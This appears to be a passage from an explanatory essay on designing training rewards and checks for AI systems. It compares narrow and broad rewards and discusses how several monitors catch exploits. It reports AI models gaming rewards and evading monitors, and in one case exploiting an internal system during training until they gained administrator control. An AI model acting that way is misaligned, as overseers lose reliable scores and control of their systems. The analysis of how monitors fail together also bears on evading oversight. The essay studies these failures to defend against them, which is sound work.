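The rewards that are hardest to fake exist for tasks that a computer can grade, which are only part of what people want from AI. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch also gives models some of its staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grades the results by the standard it expects of employees.

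In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that no model met that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 were roughly level on the index, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on the real tasks. A month earlier, the previous version of each model had scored 65%.

The tasks are few and come from one organisation, and the graders' judgment is a proxy too. Training on checkable answers may also not be what caused the gap. But the gap shows that two models can look equally capable on mostly checkable tasks and differ a good deal on work that needs judgment. Hong and colleagues had also found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones.

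A developer may therefore have to choose between a narrow reward that is hard to fake and a broader one that is easier to fake. Wang and Huang's model of divided effort can be extended to compare them. As in the earlier example, the program needs correctness and security equally, with the same diminishing returns to effort. The narrow reward measures only correctness, and the AI can't fake it. The broad reward comes from a reviewer who judges both, but the AI can also put effort into impressing the reviewer, which is worth nothing to the developer. The AI places 50% or 90% of its weight on the reward and the rest on the developer's real goal. The table gives the program's value as a share of the best possible.

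| Reward | AI gives the score 50% weight | AI gives the score 90% weight |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, can't be faked | 95% | 77% |
| Broad, impressing pays half as well as real quality | 98% | 95% |
| Broad, impressing pays equally well | 94% | 84% |
| Broad, impressing pays twice as well | 82% | 62% |

When the AI follows the score closely, the narrow reward loses a lot of value because the AI puts almost no effort into security. In that column, the broad reward is better unless effort spent impressing the reviewer raises the score about 1.3 times as much as effort spent on real quality. But this comparison assumes the AI's skill at impressing reviewers is fixed. If training improves that skill, the broad reward gets worse over time and the narrow one doesn't.

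### Combining several checks

One compromise is to use several checks, in the hope that each will catch what the others miss. METR looked for exploits in one set of runs by inspecting unusually high scores and by having a language model read the transcripts. Both methods found two of the exploits, inspecting the scores found one more, and the language model found another two. The language model therefore caught two of the three exploits found by inspecting scores, which in turn caught two of the four found by the language model. If the two methods' errors were unrelated, together they would miss one exploit in six, but five exploits are too few to tell whether the errors were unrelated.

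As with signals sent through several channels, a second check adds less when the same trick can get past both. In ImpossibleBench, AI monitors caught 86–89% of exploits on the short puzzles but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. If two monitors each miss 35% of exploits, 12% of exploits get past both when the monitors' errors are unrelated, and 24% do when the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

If the monitors' verdicts also affect the reward, training will favour the exploits that get past both, as happened with the word-based monitor that Jiang and colleagues tested. METR therefore suggests using a monitor to find exploits and then repairing the scoring, rather than punishing the model when the monitor catches it. Training then doesn't directly favour exploits that evade the monitor, because the monitor's verdicts don't affect the reward.

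Checks often have the same weakness because they come from the same source. If one person writes both the visible and the hidden tests, a misreading of the instructions will affect both. Two monitors built from the same language model are likely to miss similar things. Checks that run on one computer system can all fail together if the AI gains control of it. This is a realistic concern. Rogero describes how OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for more than two months during training and eventually gained administrator control of it.

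If the developer sets the reward as the average of a test result and a reviewer's score, a model can make up for failing the tests by impressing the reviewer. Requiring a pass on every check prevents this but rejects more good work. Three checks that each wrongly reject 5% of good work would together reject about 14% of it if their errors were independent.

Using several checks helps most when they fail for different reasons and the AI can't tamper with any of them. Lean and a human specialist work well together for this reason. Lean can check thousands of steps, and making a proof too intricate for the specialist to follow doesn't help it pass. But Lean can't determine whether the theorem is the intended one. The specialist can judge that by reading the statement and its definitions, and can fairly easily spot a trivial statement that Lean accepts. Most software has no equivalent short statement,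 so a reviewer has to judge much more of the work directly.
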